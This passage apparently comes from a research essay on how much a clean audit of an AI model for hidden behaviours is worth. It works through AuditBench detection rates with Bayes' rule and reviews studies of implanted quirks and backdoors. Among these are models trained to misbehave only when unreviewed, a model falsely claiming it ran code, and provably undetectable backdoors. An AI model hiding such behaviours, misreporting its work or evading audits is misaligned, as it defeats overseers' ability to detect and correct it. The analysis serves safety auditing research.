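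Shenoy and colleagues' add-on also shows the gap. With it, 50 of the 56 AuditBench models correctly described their behaviour at least once, yet an investigator that used the add-on succeeded in only 59% of audits. Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their best tool, while Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best tool in their own comparison, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

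An auditor may therefore report that she found nothing even though the evidence is in her records. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable investigators may miss less of this evidence. Until then, a second auditor could learn something by reading the tools' raw output as well as the first auditor's conclusions.

### What a clean audit is worth

How much a clean audit should reassure us depends on three numbers. Write *p* for the probability before the audit that a model has a given behaviour, *d* for the probability that the audit detects the behaviour if it is there, and *f* for the probability of a false alarm if it is not. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model has the behaviour after an audit that found nothing is

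$$P(\text{present}\mid\text{nothing found})=\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d)+(1-p)(1-f)}$$

Suppose 200 of 1,000 models have the behaviour, so *p* is 20%. An audit that detects 58% of cases and raises no false alarms will find 116 of the 200 and miss 84. It will also find nothing in the other 800. Of the 884 models with a clean audit, 84 have the behaviour, or about 9.5%. If the audit detects only 35.5% of cases, about 14% of the models with a clean audit have the behaviour.

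The table shows how far a clean audit would lower a probability of 20% at different detection rates from AuditBench:

| Audit | Detection rate | Probability after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, all models | 35.5% | 13.9% |
| Best black-box tool, all models | 58.0% | 9.5% |
| Best black-box tool, models trained on documents | about 85% | 3.7% |
| Best black-box tool, models trained on conversations | about 31% | 14.6% |
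| Conversation, concern for animal welfare | 94% | 1.5% |
| Conversation, agreeing with mistaken users | 27% | 15.5% |

To lower the probability from 20% to 1%, an audit would have to detect about 96% of cases.

Repeating an audit helps less when some models are harder to audit than others, because an audit that misses a behaviour once is then more likely to miss it again. If two audits with a 58% detection rate were independent, two clean results would lower the probability that the model has the behaviour from 20% to 4.2%. If the detection rate is instead 85% for half of the models and 31% for the rest, as for the best AuditBench tool, two clean results lower it only to 5.8%. If the audit always detects the same 58% of cases and misses the others, a second audit adds no information.

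Assuming no false alarms is also optimistic. Every AuditBench model has an implanted behaviour, so the benchmark does not measure how often the investigator would report one in a model that has none. The investigator always makes ten guesses, and an audit can count as a success even if nine are wrong. In practice someone would have to check all ten, and the audit would count as finding nothing only if every guess turned out to be wrong.

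False alarms weaken a positive result much more than a clean one. If the audit in the example had a false-alarm rate of 10%, the probability that a model has the behaviour despite a clean audit would be 10.4% instead of 9.5%. But 80 of the 196 models that the audit flagged would not have the behaviour.

If an audit is as likely to flag a model without the behaviour as one that has it, *d* equals *f* and the result is no evidence about whether the model has the behaviour. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) report an example in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. They trained five language models to misbehave, for instance by leaving out warnings about obvious dangers, only when their instructions said that nobody would review the answers. They also trained five controls that always behaved well. Ten prompting techniques designed to expose hidden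 behaviour produced the misbehaviour about equally often in both groups.

Kane and colleagues could tell the groups apart by briefly training each model on open examples of the bad behaviour, changing only about 5% of its parameters. The models that already had the behaviour learned to show it more widely than the controls did. The method also worked on a behaviour nobody had implanted, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's habit of claiming to have run code when it had not. Training 5% of the adjustable parameters produced this habit at 64% of the strength that training all of them did. For two behaviours that an earlier search had not found in the model, lashing out in anger and recommending hard drugs, the figure was zero. But the auditor has to choose a behaviour and supply examples of it, so the method can only test for behaviours someone already suspects. Kane and colleagues also haven't compared it with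 other methods in a realistic audit.

### Why the rates do not carry over

The 58% from AuditBench is not a suitable value for the formula in an audit of a multimodal model. AuditBench measures how often an investigator finds one strong behaviour that someone recently added to a language model, whereas associations learned from web data are numerous, often weak, and part of the model from the start.

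Whether a language model has a secret loyalty to Russia is a reasonable question, and 20% might be a sensible starting probability. But a model trained on billions of web images learns so many associations that it almost certainly has some that nobody anticipated. If we start at 99%, a clean audit with a 58% detection rate lowers the probability only to 97.7%. It would be more useful to ask which associations remain and how much harm they could do, but AuditBench does not measure that.

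An audit that finds nothing is even less informative when the associations are weak. Suppose a model has 50 weak associations, and an audit has a 2% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The audit will then find none of them 36% of the time (0.98<sup>50</sup>).

Detection also depends on how a model acquired the behaviour. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to implant three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in small language models. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. White-box tools still found the quirk much more easily in some models than in others, and no ranking of the training methods held across all quirks and tools.

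The researchers then trained new models on the first models' answers. One tool, which describes a model's internal activity in words, led to the right quirk in 41.1% of tests on the original models but only 16.3% on the new ones. Quirks were also usually hard to find when the researchers had built them into a normal stage of training instead of adding them afterwards. Szablewski and colleagues expect behaviours learned even earlier to be harder still to detect, because they would be more mixed up with everything else the model learned. They did not test this, but associations learned from the web are an extreme case of early learning.

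Their best results also came from comparing a model with a version that lacked the quirk. An auditor of CLIP has no comparable version, such as one that learned everything except the link between violins and concert halls. Shenoy and colleagues' add-on also did worse on behaviours that were already in the model when they trained it. When they implanted two AuditBench behaviours after training the add-on, the models described them in 22% and 26% of answers. When the behaviours were there before training, the figures fell to 8% and 10%.

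Even similar associations can differ in how easy they are to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) trained language models to answer medical questions with one of three demographic biases. The models were too quick to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women, chose aggressive treatment for young patients, or gave Asian patients low doses. An automated auditor investigated 163 of these models, starting from ten answers that showed the bias. It did best on race and worst on age, and was more successful when the model's written reasoning mentioned the bias (correlation 0.79). CLIP writes no text, so an auditor can't hold the conversations that AuditBench uses as its starting point.

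The AuditBench models were trained not to reveal their behaviour, but nobody trains CLIP to hide an association it learned from the web, such as a link between violins and concert halls. This difference makes web-learned associations easier to find, and a strong one may show up in simple tests. For weak associations, though, the AuditBench rates are more likely to overestimate than underestimate how often an audit would find them.

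### The nearest tests on multimodal models

Multimodal models do not seem to have a benchmark like AuditBench. The closest is the set of 654 vision-language models that Varma and colleagues used to test RaVL. They fine-tuned each one on pictures in which an image feature usually appeared with a particular label. In some cases the feature was a red rectangle added to pictures of one digit or one kind of clothing, and in others it was an object that appeared with another in ordinary photographs.

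RaVL's results show how much harder weak associations are to find. For the 285 models with the weakest correlations, the published averages imply that about 43% of its top ten results were correct, while random choice would give about 25%. For the models with the strongest correlations, 91.1% were correct. These figures measure the share of RaVL's results that were correct, not how often it found the planted correlation, so an auditor can't use them as *d* in the formula.

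The test was also easier than a real audit because each model had one planted correlation, RaVL had correctly labelled pictures to work with, and the researchers included only models that had clearly learned the correlation. A closer equivalent of AuditBench would include many associations of different strengths, some learned during the main training rather than in fine-tuning. It would also need models without those associations, to measure false alarms.

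Such a benchmark would have to confirm that the models have the behaviours. When Kane and colleagues screened 13 of the smaller AuditBench models, based on Qwen3-14B, only seven clearly showed the behaviour they were supposed to have. If an investigator finds nothing in one of the other six, there may have been little to find.

### Planted behaviours that no efficient audit can detect

Better tools and benchmarks will not reveal every kind of hidden behaviour. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a dishonest trainer can plant behaviours that no efficient audit can detect. An audit is "efficient" here if its computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

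The behaviour is a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key control the model's answer by changing an input very slightly. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that decides on loans. The company could then sell customers small changes to their applications that guarantee approval, and the bank would see nothing wrong in its tests.

In the first of the theorem's two main versions, the auditor can only give the model inputs and look at the outputs. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a trainer can add such a backdoor to any model, and that no efficient auditor without the key can find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ. The result assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which much of internet security also relies on.

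In the second version, the auditor has the weights and the training data as well, but still has no efficient way to tell a model with the backdoor from an honestly trained one noticeably better than chance. This proof covers only certain simple training methods, including one for networks with a single hidden layer, and not the training of a modern multimodal model. It also assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve certain mathematical problems, such as some about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions).

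If these assumptions hold, *d* and *f* are practically equal for such a backdoor, so a clean audit leaves a 20% probability unchanged. A buyer who does not trust the trainer would need another kind of protection. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest checking the training process, or adding random noise to each input before the model processes it. They warn that a trainer who knows about the noise may be able to design the backdoor to withstand it.

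The theorem applies only when someone plants the behaviour on purpose and keeps a key. Ordinary training on web data involves no key, and nobody designs the resulting associations to look like chance. The undetectable backdoor must also have no visible effect on nearly all normal inputs, or ordinary tests would reveal it. An association between violins and concert halls affects how a model handles ordinary photographs of violins, and an auditor who thinks to compare violins in different rooms can observe it. The proof therefore gives no reason to think associations learned from web data are undetectable.

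Even deliberate planting does not always protect a behaviour from detection. Goldwasser and colleagues think a backdoor would probably be detectable if the attacker controlled only some of the training data and not the training itself. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a related result for a secret rule that reaches the model only through the labels of its training examples. If the model can learn the rule from these labels, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it too by repeating the training. The attacker can't use this method to plant a rule that is too hard to learn from the labels.

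Kaneko's proof is about reconstructing a rule from examples of inputs that do and do not trigger it. The defender must already have those examples, so the proof does not show that an auditor could discover that the rule exists. To discover an association learned from web data, an auditor also has to try an input that reveals it, even though no known theorem of this kind rules out its discovery.
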